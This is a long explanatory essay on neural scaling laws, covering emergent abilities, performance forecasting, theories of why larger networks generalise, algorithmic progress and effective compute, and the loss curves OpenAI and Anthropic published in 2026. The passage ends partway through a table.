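Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave out most of what people want from a model. The formula puts Chinchilla's loss about 0.06 below Gopher's, but DeepMind could not have used it to predict that the MMLU score would rise by 7.6 points. Loss is an average over every token, and many useful abilities affect very few of them. Suppose one token in 100,000 belongs to the answer to an arithmetic problem. If a model's loss on those tokens fell from 2 to 0, its arithmetic would go from poor to perfect, but its average loss would fall by only 0.00002.

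In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from small models' results. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, and accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion. In Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at 68 billion. If abilities generally appear this way, tests on small models don't show what a larger one will do, including anything dangerous.

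Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied the next year in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only if the answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct option above the others. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

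A simple calculation reproduces the effect. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then the per-token accuracy raised to the power of 10.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of tokens right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
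| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises by less than a quarter, while the last rises more than eightfold. A weaker model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 would get the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts, so it would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. Someone looking only at final scores would conclude that the model had no ability, even though it was getting half the tokens right.

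This explains many sudden jumps well, but it doesn't explain why per-token accuracy rises, or why a model gets better at arithmetic at one size and not at another. Finding a smooth curve in hindsight also isn't the same as forecasting a jump, because someone still has to predict when per-token accuracy will reach 0.95. And for many purposes the harsh metric is the right one. A bank can't use an account number with nine correct digits out of ten, so the sudden rise in usefulness is real even if the underlying improvement is gradual.

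Some results don't fit this explanation. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews tasks on which larger models do worse, and others on which performance first falls and then recovers. All-or-nothing scoring can't produce these patterns from steady improvement, because in the example above, higher accuracy per token always raises the chance of getting the whole answer right. The review concludes that well-chosen metrics remove some of the irregularity but not all of it. It cites a 2024 study by Du and colleagues that linked some abilities to thresholds in the loss. Wei and colleagues had suggested that exact matching might disguise gradual progress, but thought this could be only part of the explanation.

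### Predicting task performance from small models

If most abilities improve smoothly under the right metric, researchers should be able to forecast them. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) lists several methods they have tried. Some fit accuracy directly against compute. Others first predict the model's loss on the correct answers to a task, then convert that loss into accuracy. The conversion can magnify small errors. In the ten-token example, someone who forecasts a per-token accuracy of 0.97 when the true value is 0.95 will predict a score of 74% instead of 60%.

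Scaling laws have so far had a mixed record of predicting performance on downstream tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss. After a suitable transformation, the results lay close to a straight line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could also completely change the trend. A developer who relies on such a law therefore needs a reason to think it holds for the task in question, and nobody has a dependable way of knowing this in advance.

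*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a formula to forecast a model's accuracy on a task. The network learned from the training records of openly available models. Its inputs are a model's accuracy on the task so far and that model's losses on individual tokens, rather than the average loss. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped scaling law. It also worked for families of models it had not trained on.

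This is a clear improvement, and it suggests that a single average loss leaves out useful information. But an average error of two points can include a large error on the one task where accuracy suddenly rises, and accuracy is easy to predict on a task where it hardly changes. The network also relies on earlier scores. If these are all at chance, they may give little indication of when the model will start to improve.

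Researchers also disagree about how well a model's loss predicts its capabilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* argues that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even when nobody could have predicted what those would be. *Forecasting Downstream Performance* cites a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues in which models with almost the same loss differed substantially in task performance. The first claim is more plausible for models trained on similar data. If one model predicts computer code better and another predicts novels better, they can have the same average loss, but there is no reason to expect them to be equally good at programming.

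Post-training further weakens the link between loss and abilities, as it did for GPT-4o and o3. So when OpenAI or Anthropic publishes a curve of falling loss, outsiders can learn how well the company's models predict one body of text. To estimate the models' abilities from that curve, they need test results from models with similar training data and post-training.

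## Why does making networks larger work at all?

A scaling law describes how loss falls as networks grow, but doesn't explain why. Large networks can memorise their training data, so it's surprising that they do well on anything else. Even if they generalise, it's not obvious why their loss should follow a power law, or why the same curve should hold for networks that differ in size by a factor of thousands.

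### Networks that can memorise their data

Statisticians have good reason to distrust models with too many parameters. A flexible enough model can fit any set of examples, including their errors and chance patterns, and a model that has fitted these will usually do badly on new cases. Classical learning theory makes this precise with capacity, a measure of how many different labellings of a dataset a class of models can fit. If capacity is small compared with the number of examples, a model's error on its training data is a reliable guide to its error on new data.

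Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this explains little about neural networks. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training. Inception, a convolutional network with about 1.65 million parameters, learned to classify every training photograph correctly and got 85.75% of new ones right. The researchers then replaced all the training labels with random ones, so a frog might be labelled a truck, and trained the same design with the same settings. It still got every training photograph right, which it could only do by memorizing the labels. On new photographs it scored 9.78%, about the same as guessing.

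Memorising random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the correct ones. On the larger ImageNet collection, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

Both CIFAR-10 runs used the same network, training algorithm and number of photographs, but the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points with the true labels and 90 with random ones. The network's capacity therefore can't explain why the gap was small with true labels. The usual precautions against memorising can't explain it either, because random cropping and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

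In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) studied what happens as a model grows past the point where it can fit all its training data. They used a simple network and 10,000 handwritten digits. The network's first layer computed fixed random features of each image, and they trained only the weights on those features. As they added features, the error on new digits fell and then rose, as the textbooks predict. With 10,000 features, one for each training example, the model was useless on new digits. With more features than that, the error fell again and ended up below its earlier minimum, a pattern they called double descent.

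A small example shows how extra features can help. Suppose a model must output 1 for a single training example, whose only feature has the value 0.1. The feature needs a weight of 10, so a new example with a value of 0.2 gets an output of 2. If the model also has a second feature, with the value 1 in the training example, many pairs of weights fit perfectly. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.10 and 0.99. With those weights, raising the first feature to 0.2 changes the output by only about 0.01.

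At the peak, a model has just enough features to fit its data, so it has to give some of them huge weights. With more features, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the training method picks a set with small weights. When Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with a curve, the overall size of the weights was 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the second curve was smoother. Near the peak, extra data can make a model perform worse, according to *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019), because it can bring a model of fixed size to the point where it can only just fit the data.

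Much of the peak seems to come from relying on a single network. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels. The best possible prediction for such labels gives each of the ten categories a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.303. Near the peak, ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they gave high probabilities to wrong categories. Cheng and Spiegel also used a noisier training method that samples many plausible networks, and the averaged predictions of eight such runs had a loss of 2.303. They still consider the cause of double descent in modern networks poorly understood.

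Double descent probably has little to do with why language models improve with size. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of these models, perhaps because of training practices such as stopping early. Language models also have much less opportunity to memorise. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and a model that sees each token only once predicts it before learning from it, so its training loss is close to its loss on new text. The puzzle about memorising is therefore most serious for networks trained repeatedly on a limited dataset, as image classifiers are.

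### Why short descriptions generalise

Andrew Gordon Wilson thinks older theory already covers all this. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces the main results with much simpler models. One is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰, which can memorise noise but learns a simpler pattern when there is one. It is trained with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the perfect fit with the smallest penalty uses only the constant and x. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses the high powers to fit the noise.

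Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning a preference for some solutions that doesn't rule out others. He contrasts it with a hard restriction, such as allowing only straight lines. A restricted model can't learn a complicated pattern however much data it gets, while the penalised polynomial can use more of its terms when they are needed to fit the data.

Simple solutions should do better on new cases because there are fewer of them, so it is less likely that a bad one fits the examples by luck. In a fixed programming language, we can write about 2.5 × 10³⁰ rules in 100 bits or fewer. A rule that is wrong at least 10% of the time has at most a 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶, of getting 1,000 random examples right. Multiplying these numbers gives less than one chance in 10¹⁵ that any bad rule of this length fits all the examples. So if we find a 100-bit rule that fits, it is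 almost certainly right more than 90% of the time. With 1,000 bits we can write about 2 × 10³⁰¹ rules, so huge numbers of bad ones could fit by luck, and the argument no longer works.

Wilson uses a more general version that allows some training errors:

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of examples and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. P is a weight that we give each possible model before seeing the data, with larger weights for models that have shorter descriptions. For a model that compresses to C bits, ln(1/P) is about 0.69 × C. With 50,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, the square root comes to:

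| Compressed size of the model | Most that true error can exceed training error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 0.08 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.26 |
| 166,000 bits | 1.07 |

Recording 50,000 random labels from ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that has memorised them can't be compressed to much less than that. The last row guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't be higher than 1. This is the correct result, since such a network does fail on new photographs. A network that has learned real patterns may compress much further, so this approach can distinguish Zhang's two runs, which capacity couldn't do. Wilson cites a 2022 study by Lotfi and colleagues that used a bound of this kind to show, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

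Language models with a lower loss compress text better, but Greene points out that recovering the text also requires the model. The smallest Qwen3 model easily beat gzip on news articles when he counted only the encoded text. But the sample was one megabyte and the model's parameters take up 600 megabytes, so counting both gives about 4,800 bits per byte of text, compared with 8 for uncompressed text. By this measure, the model beats zstd, another ordinary compression program, only on collections larger than about 2.9 gigabytes.

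The sender can avoid sending the parameters if it and the receiver start with identical random networks. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the untrained network's predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both train on it in the same way. They repeat this for each batch with the updated network. The total length of the message is the sum of the losses over the training run, plus the length of a short program, however many parameters the network has. So a network with hundreds of billions of parameters can still provide a short description of its training data if it learns quickly.

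Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, accept the theorems but think there is a hidden assumption in the word "simple". The counting argument works for any list of rules fixed in advance, even if every rule on it is very complicated. We could also give any rule a short code by choosing a different programming language. The number of parameters is a poor guide to simplicity too. The family of curves sin(αx) has one parameter but infinite capacity, because a large enough α makes the curve wiggle as fast as necessary.

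Sterkenburg and colleagues think the bounds that Wilson relies on are useful only if the data happen to contain the kinds of patterns that neural networks tend to learn. Wilson argues that they do, citing work by Goldblum and colleagues suggesting that networks tend to learn, and real-world data tend to contain, patterns that a short program can produce. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard this as a substantial claim about the data that itself needs explaining, and suggest that part of the explanation may lie in how people collect and organise datasets.

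Wilson seems to be right that the older theory permits what Zhang and colleagues found, but that theory doesn't explain why training reaches a compressible network. He says it is still unclear why larger networks seem more strongly biased towards compressible solutions. Among the solutions that fit the training data, there may be many more good ones than bad ones, and the good ones may take up a growing share of the space as networks get larger. In support, he cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameters at random until they found a network with a low training loss. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained normally, so the bias seems to come largely from the network's design rather than the training algorithm.

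### The dimension of the data

Even if simplicity explains why networks generalise, it doesn't explain how fast their loss should fall as they get larger. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) try to calculate that rate from the geometry of the data.

Suppose a network has to learn a smooth function of d variables. It cuts the space of possible inputs into N small cubes, with N proportional to its number of parameters, and fits a flat surface in each. The sides of the cubes have length s = N^(−1/d). Within a cube, a flat surface misses a smooth curved one by an amount proportional to s², and the loss is proportional to the square of that, so

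loss above the minimum ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

The exponent α is therefore 4/d. With two variables, using 16 times as many cubes makes their sides a quarter as long and reduces the loss to 1/256 of its previous value. With eight variables, the same increase reduces the loss only to a quarter.

The d in this formula is usually much smaller than the number of pixels in an image. A photograph of a head has thousands of pixels, but photographs that differ only in the angle of the head vary along a single dimension. Mathematicians call the shape formed by such data a manifold. Sharma and Kaplan estimated d from activity in a trained network's last hidden layer, using the distances between each example and its nearest neighbours. They could then compare this estimate with the exponent, which they measured separately by training networks of different sizes.

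The theory did well in controlled tests. In one, "student" networks were trained to imitate random "teacher" networks that depended on between 2 and 19 variables. The measured dimension was close to 4/α throughout. In another, the teacher's output was the sum of two separate functions of three variables each. The data then had about six dimensions, but the student's loss fell as if there were three, as the theory predicts when a student can learn the two functions separately. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 also matched the formula quite well.

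Language models didn't match the formula 4/d. Their exponent of 0.076 in Kaplan's law implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in GPT-2. However, 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, because loss can fall faster if the function has special structure, as it did with the two separate functions. The GPT-2 result is therefore consistent with the theory, but a lower limit is a weak prediction. Measurements of dimension are also unreliable above about 20.

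The real mismatch may well be larger. The theory concerns loss above a minimum, and Kaplan's law includes no minimum. The refitted Chinchilla formula does include one, and its exponent for parameters, 0.348, would imply only 11 or 12 dimensions.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to training data. With D examples spread over d dimensions, the distance from a new case to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the exponent for data should also be proportional to 1/d. But when they kept a small model's size fixed and gave it more and more data, the gap between its loss and a final value shrank in proportion to 1/D, whatever the data were. When they fixed the data and widened the network, the gap shrank in proportion to 1/width.

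Some of their results fit the geometric theory well. Merging image categories into broader ones left the exponents unchanged, while using different images or adding noise changed them a lot, as expected if the exponent depends on how the inputs vary. But when they compared exponents with measured dimensions on standard image collections, they found the relationship "less clear" than in artificial tests.

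### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from skills. They assume that predicting text depends on a very long list of separate facts and abilities, such as continuing a numbered list, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a given skill or it hasn't, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. They also assume that the skills' frequencies follow a power law, so that the kth most common skill matters for a share of tokens

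p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the number that makes all the shares add up to 1. For α = 0.5 it is about 2.612. The most common skill then matters for 38% of tokens and the hundredth for 0.038%.

Now suppose that each token depends on one skill, and that the loss on it is b before the network learns that skill and a afterwards. Once the network has learned n skills, its average loss is

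L = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens that need a skill the network hasn't learned. For large n, we can replace it with the area under the curve k^(−1.5) from n onwards, which is 2/√n. Dividing by 2.612 gives about 0.77/√n.

| Skills learned (n) | Share of tokens that need an unlearned skill |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.77% |

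The leftover loss is proportional to n^(−0.5), so learning a hundred times as many skills cuts it to a tenth. For other values of α, the same steps give n^(−α). The smooth curve is the sum of thousands of sudden jumps, so the theory can explain why average loss falls predictably even if individual abilities appear abruptly.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, then a network with 100 times as many parameters can learn 100 times as many skills, and the exponent for parameters is also α. The data requirement grows faster. Suppose a network needs some minimum number of examples of a skill to learn it. The 10,000th skill is 1,000 times rarer than the 100th, so reaching it takes 1,000 times as much data. The exponent for data is therefore α/(α+1), or one third in this example.

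Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on 500 artificial puzzles. To solve each one, a network had to tell whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Some puzzles came up much more often than others. Networks learned individual puzzles suddenly, and their average loss fell as a power law. This shows that the mechanism works, but the researchers had given the data exactly the structure the theory assumes.

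Michaud and colleagues then tested models from Pythia, a family of open language models, ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. For some tokens, loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on many skills at once. But they admit that treating everything a network learns as a set of separate pieces was probably their riskiest assumption, and that a theory of gradual learning might be simpler.

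They also tried to find the skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and worked out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on each token. They then grouped tokens for which these effects were similar. Many of the groups made sense. One contained tokens that continued a sequence of numbers, even though the numbers differed. Pythia's loss fell with an exponent of about 0.083, so the theory predicts that group size falls in proportion to rank to the power −1.08. The measured power was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

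This test is too loose to tell us much. A power of −1.24 implies an α of 0.24, so halving the leftover loss would take about 18 times as many parameters. With an α of 0.083, it would take about 4,200 times as many. The exponent in the refitted Chinchilla formula implies a power of −1.35, which is slightly closer to the measurement than the −1.08 that Michaud and colleagues expected.

The theory also predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, which seems to be wrong. Sharma and Kaplan had already noted that published exponents for data were almost always slightly larger. The refitted Chinchilla formula has 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, while the theory would give 0.258 for data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the quantization model accurately predicts the exponent for parameters but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It offers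 several alternatives, including the "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. With some modern training algorithms, each skill takes about the same time to learn, however rare it is. The two exponents are then equal, which is closer to the published results.

### The statistics of language

Researchers can count the words in a text, though they can't directly observe a list of skills. By Zipf's law, the most common word in a text appears about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third. Under Heaps' law, the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. The information that two neighbouring stretches of text share also seems to grow as a power of their length, a pattern known as Hilberg's law.

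*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) proves a chain of theorems leading from Zipf's law, through Heaps' law and Hilberg's hypothesis, to a scaling law for loss. If its assumptions hold, the power law comes from the text itself, so different kinds of network should show it. That would help explain why changing a network's design usually shifts the curve without changing its slope.

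Another group of theories uses models simple enough to solve exactly, including random-feature models like the one Belkin and colleagues used. The training data for these models vary a lot in some directions and only slightly in others. If the amount of variation falls off as a power law from the strongest direction to the weakest, then the variation missed by a model that captures the strongest n directions also falls as a power law as n grows, by the same arithmetic as for skills. But according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), it is unclear how well such models represent language modelling. One difference is that a language model learns its own features, which a random-feature model can't do.

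Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) give the best quantitative result so far in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. It makes sense that these two quantities would matter together, because weak correlations between distant tokens can only be detected in a large sample of text. More data should therefore let a model use more context, which makes the next token easier to predict.

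Cagnetta and colleagues use these two measurements to predict the exponent for data, without adjusting any constants to fit the result. Their prediction closely matched the losses of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models that they trained on two very different text collections, TinyStories and WikiText. Predicting the exponent this way is a much harder test than fitting a curve afterwards. However, the prediction covers only the effect of more data, and both collections are tiny compared with what leading models train on.

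A rival view is that power laws come mostly from the networks. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, summarises three papers that argue for this. A language model has to represent many more features than it has units in a layer, so the features overlap and interfere with each other, which adds a term to the loss that falls as 1/width. If developers increase depth in proportion to width, the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of the width, so this term would fall as N^(−1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is very close to the 0.348 in the refitted Chinchilla formula. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) builds on the same three papers and proposes that the exponents are fixed, and that changing the data or the design changes only the constants in front.

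These views make different predictions about new kinds of text. If the statistics of language set the exponent, computer code and novels should probably have different exponents, whereas universal exponents would be the same for both. Bahri and colleagues' results on images and the success of Cagnetta's formula both favour the first view. But exponents are hard to measure precisely, partly because the estimates depend on what minimum loss the researcher assumes, so a small difference between two kinds of text could easily go unnoticed.

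### Good scores without insight

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) object to judging intelligence by accuracy or loss if compute is unlimited. They consider tasks whose answers can be checked reliably, such as proving a theorem when a program can check the proof. A system could go through every possible proof, shortest first, until one passes. If a proof exists, this always works, even if the system knows no mathematics, though it could take longer than the age of the universe. Achille and Soatto call a system that succeeds by brute force a "savant".

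On such tasks, the benefit of learning is speed. Achille and Soatto prove that the largest possible speed-up depends on how much information the training data share with the solution. Each shared bit can halve the time, so 30 bits can make the search about a billion times faster. They conclude that charts of accuracy against model size can be misleading, and that success per unit of time or compute would be a better measure. A system that solves 80% of a set of problems at the first attempt has the same accuracy as one that solves 80% by making a million attempts at each and keeping whatever passes the check, but the first has learned far more that is useful for the task.

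No existing system gets good results on hard problems by pure brute force. Random guessing almost never finds even a ten-token answer, so a system that regularly finds long answers with a realistic amount of compute must have learned a lot about which answers to try. The objection that scaling is just brute force applies more to scores that rise because the developer paid for more attempts than to pretraining loss, where the model must assign probabilities before it sees the next token and can't try again.

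Achille and Soatto also challenge the idea that simplicity helps learning. They prove that the speed-up is limited by the length of the shortest description of the process that produced the data. If that process were very simple, there would be little to learn and the gains would soon stop. This conflicts with Wilson less than it seems to. Suppose ten trillion bits of text come from a process that takes ten billion bits to describe. The text is very compressible, because it is a thousand times longer than its shortest description, but a model trained on it still has billions of bits to learn.

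These theories reveal little about what a particular model has learned. Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish that question from the one they address, which is how training produces models that generalise. A compression bound can guarantee that a network will recognise most new photographs of frogs without showing how it does so. The dimension of the data is a single number, and two networks trained on data of the same dimension could rely on quite different features. Theories based on the statistics of text make much the same prediction for every network trained on that text, so they can't explain why one model can do arithmetic and another can't.

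The quantization model comes closest. According to Michaud and colleagues, if their hypothesis is correct, understanding a network reduces to listing its quanta. Such a list would be a bit like the catalogue of bugs in children's subtraction that Brown and VanLehn tried to explain, since it would let us predict which problems a model gets right. But the groups that Michaud and colleagues found are only sets of examples, taken from 10,000 tokens and a model with 19 million parameters. To find out whether the tokens in a group depend on the same mechanism, someone would have to trace the computation inside the network.

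## How much of the gain in capability comes from scale alone?

Theories of scaling explain why loss falls when a network gets more parameters, data or compute. But developers rarely change only those things. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and the models of 2026, they also changed network design, training algorithms, the way they select text, and everything that happens after pretraining. A bigger GPT-2 would certainly have predicted text better, but it's much less clear how close it would have come to a 2026 model.

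### Three meanings of "scale alone"

In the strictest sense, scale alone means more compute with a fixed recipe. For example, a developer would keep GPT-2's design, training algorithm and source of text, but train a much larger version on much more text. This is close to what a scaling law describes.

In a looser sense, the gains from scale also include those from methods that help only in large training runs. For example, a technique that keeps training stable across thousands of chips does nothing for a model that fits on one chip, but the large run would fail without it.

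In the broadest sense, scale covers growth in any input, including reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while answering. A count of training compute leaves out the compute used while answering. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP to write a 200-token answer, and a hundred times as much to write 20,000 tokens of reasoning and answer combined.

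### Effective compute

Researchers call the contribution of better methods algorithmic progress. They measure it by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the name a bit of a misnomer, because better data can also reduce the compute needed.

To put methods and compute on the same scale, researchers use effective compute:

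effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

Suppose a developer needs 10²³ FLOP to reach a certain loss in 2020, and better methods reach it with 10²² FLOP in 2024, a tenfold gain in efficiency. If the developer then trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, it should do as well as a model trained with 2020 methods and 10²⁶ FLOP. Effective compute has grown 1,000-fold, because the developer used 100 times as much compute and the methods were 10 times as efficient. Since these factors multiply, the credit is usually divided in proportion to their logarithms. Compute supplied two of the three factors of ten, so it gets two-thirds of the credit.

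Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate of the efficiency gain. They collected more than 200 published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and tokens become more effective each year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 22 months. They also concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to the improvement in performance than better methods had.

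We can combine their range with the growth in training compute since 2010, a factor of about 4.4 a year:

| Time for the compute needed to halve | Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Compute's share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 months | 1.5 times | 6.4 times | 80% |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 12 times | 59% |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 44 times | 39% |
| 2 months | 64 times | 280 times | 26% |

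In the central estimate, compute accounts for a bit more than half of the gain, but anything from about a quarter to four-fifths is consistent with the data. One difficulty is that newer models were mostly also bigger, so it is hard to separate the effect of the year from that of compute by fitting a formula to published results. The third row is included because Epoch AI thinks the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and perhaps tenfold or more. Epoch AI also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

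### Methods that pay off at scale

Dividing the credit like this assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every size. Suppose instead that the loss above its minimum falls as C^(−0.10) with an old method and as C^(−0.12) with a new one. Let C be compute, and let the two methods do equally well at C = 1. To match the new method with compute C, the old one needs C^1.2.

| Compute used by the new method | Compute the old method needs to match it | Efficiency gain |
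|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 times |
| 1 million | 16 million | 16 times |
| 1 billion | 63 billion | 63 times |

A researcher who compared the methods in the smallest run would conclude there had been no progress. The credit given to each change also depends on which is made first. Suppose a company increases its compute a millionfold and switches to the new method. If it adds the compute first, the switch looks like a 16-fold gain. If it switches first, the switch appears worthless and the whole gain appears to come from compute. The final model is the same in both cases, so there's no fact about which way of dividing the credit is correct.

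In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimate, based on the work of Ho and colleagues, that methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models to see how much worse the models got, and could account for a gain of less than 10 times. From the published literature, they estimated that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10. That leaves a gain of over 200 times unexplained.

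Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes using two designs, the transformer and the older LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage was much larger in big runs. Most other innovations showed little such effect, which fits the earlier finding that a new design usually shifts the scaling curve without changing its slope. By extending the trends to larger runs, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

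This is good evidence for counting scale-dependent methods separately, but the large figure comes from extrapolating far beyond small experiments. Such extrapolation also misled the developers who followed Kaplan's law. Fogelson has since stressed that the study measures progress by loss, not task performance, and that it doesn't claim better data must explain the rest of the gap.

### Better text in small runs

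In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained their own models to measure the contribution of data. They chose an openly published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. Training a 2019 design on 2025 text, for example, shows how much the newer text helps an old design. Their runs used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, slightly more than it took to train the original 2017 transformer.

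The researchers couldn't compare the models' losses fairly because each model had trained on different text. Instead, they used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks and did repeated runs to reduce noise. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had improved efficiency 12.0-fold and better models 3.7-fold. These improvements were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. On a logarithmic scale, better data accounts for about two-thirds of the gain.

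Although the collections also grew, most of the 12-fold gain probably came from better selection of text. OpenWebText, the 2019 collection, had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, while later collections drew on scrapes of the whole web. But by Chinchilla's ratio, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 5.8 billion tokens, so OpenWebText could supply enough without repetition. The 2025 collection used a trained classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model.

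The balance could be quite different at the frontier, since 10²⁶ FLOP is ten million times 10¹⁹. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from good text even when it is mixed with a lot of rubbish. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times.

They also think that efficiency is the wrong measure of work on model design. Much of that work kept training from failing as runs got bigger, for example by preventing the weight updates from exploding or the chips from running out of memory. FlashAttention, a faster way to do a transformer's most memory-hungry calculation, and mixture-of-experts designs are part of this work. Their main benefit would barely show up in a small run, so the factor of 3.7 probably understates what model research did for the largest models.

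### The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures from much larger models. Pachocki argued that progress in training better compressors, or equivalently better predictors, is the key to understanding advances in AI, and that other methods mostly make use of the intelligence this produces. He published the figures partly to support common limits on AI development based on loss and other measurements.

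*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses on OpenAI's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026. Perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the unreleased model. OpenAI reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

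*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that language models' average benchmark scores rose almost linearly with how well the models compressed text. But the paper came out before the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering.

Even if loss predicted ability perfectly, we still wouldn't know how much scale contributed, because better data and better designs also lower the loss. OpenAI plotted its figures against time, and Raschka regretted that it hadn't plotted them against training compute. That chart would show whether the newer models had used more compute or had achieved a lower loss with the same amount.

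Anthropic published its own curve in December, but it used different data, so its numbers aren't comparable with OpenAI's. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Two more Sonnet models stayed at 0.279. By April 2026 Mythos Preview had reached 0.250, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November.

### The same loss, different abilities

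Kaplan published Anthropic's curve together with an argument that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. He compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
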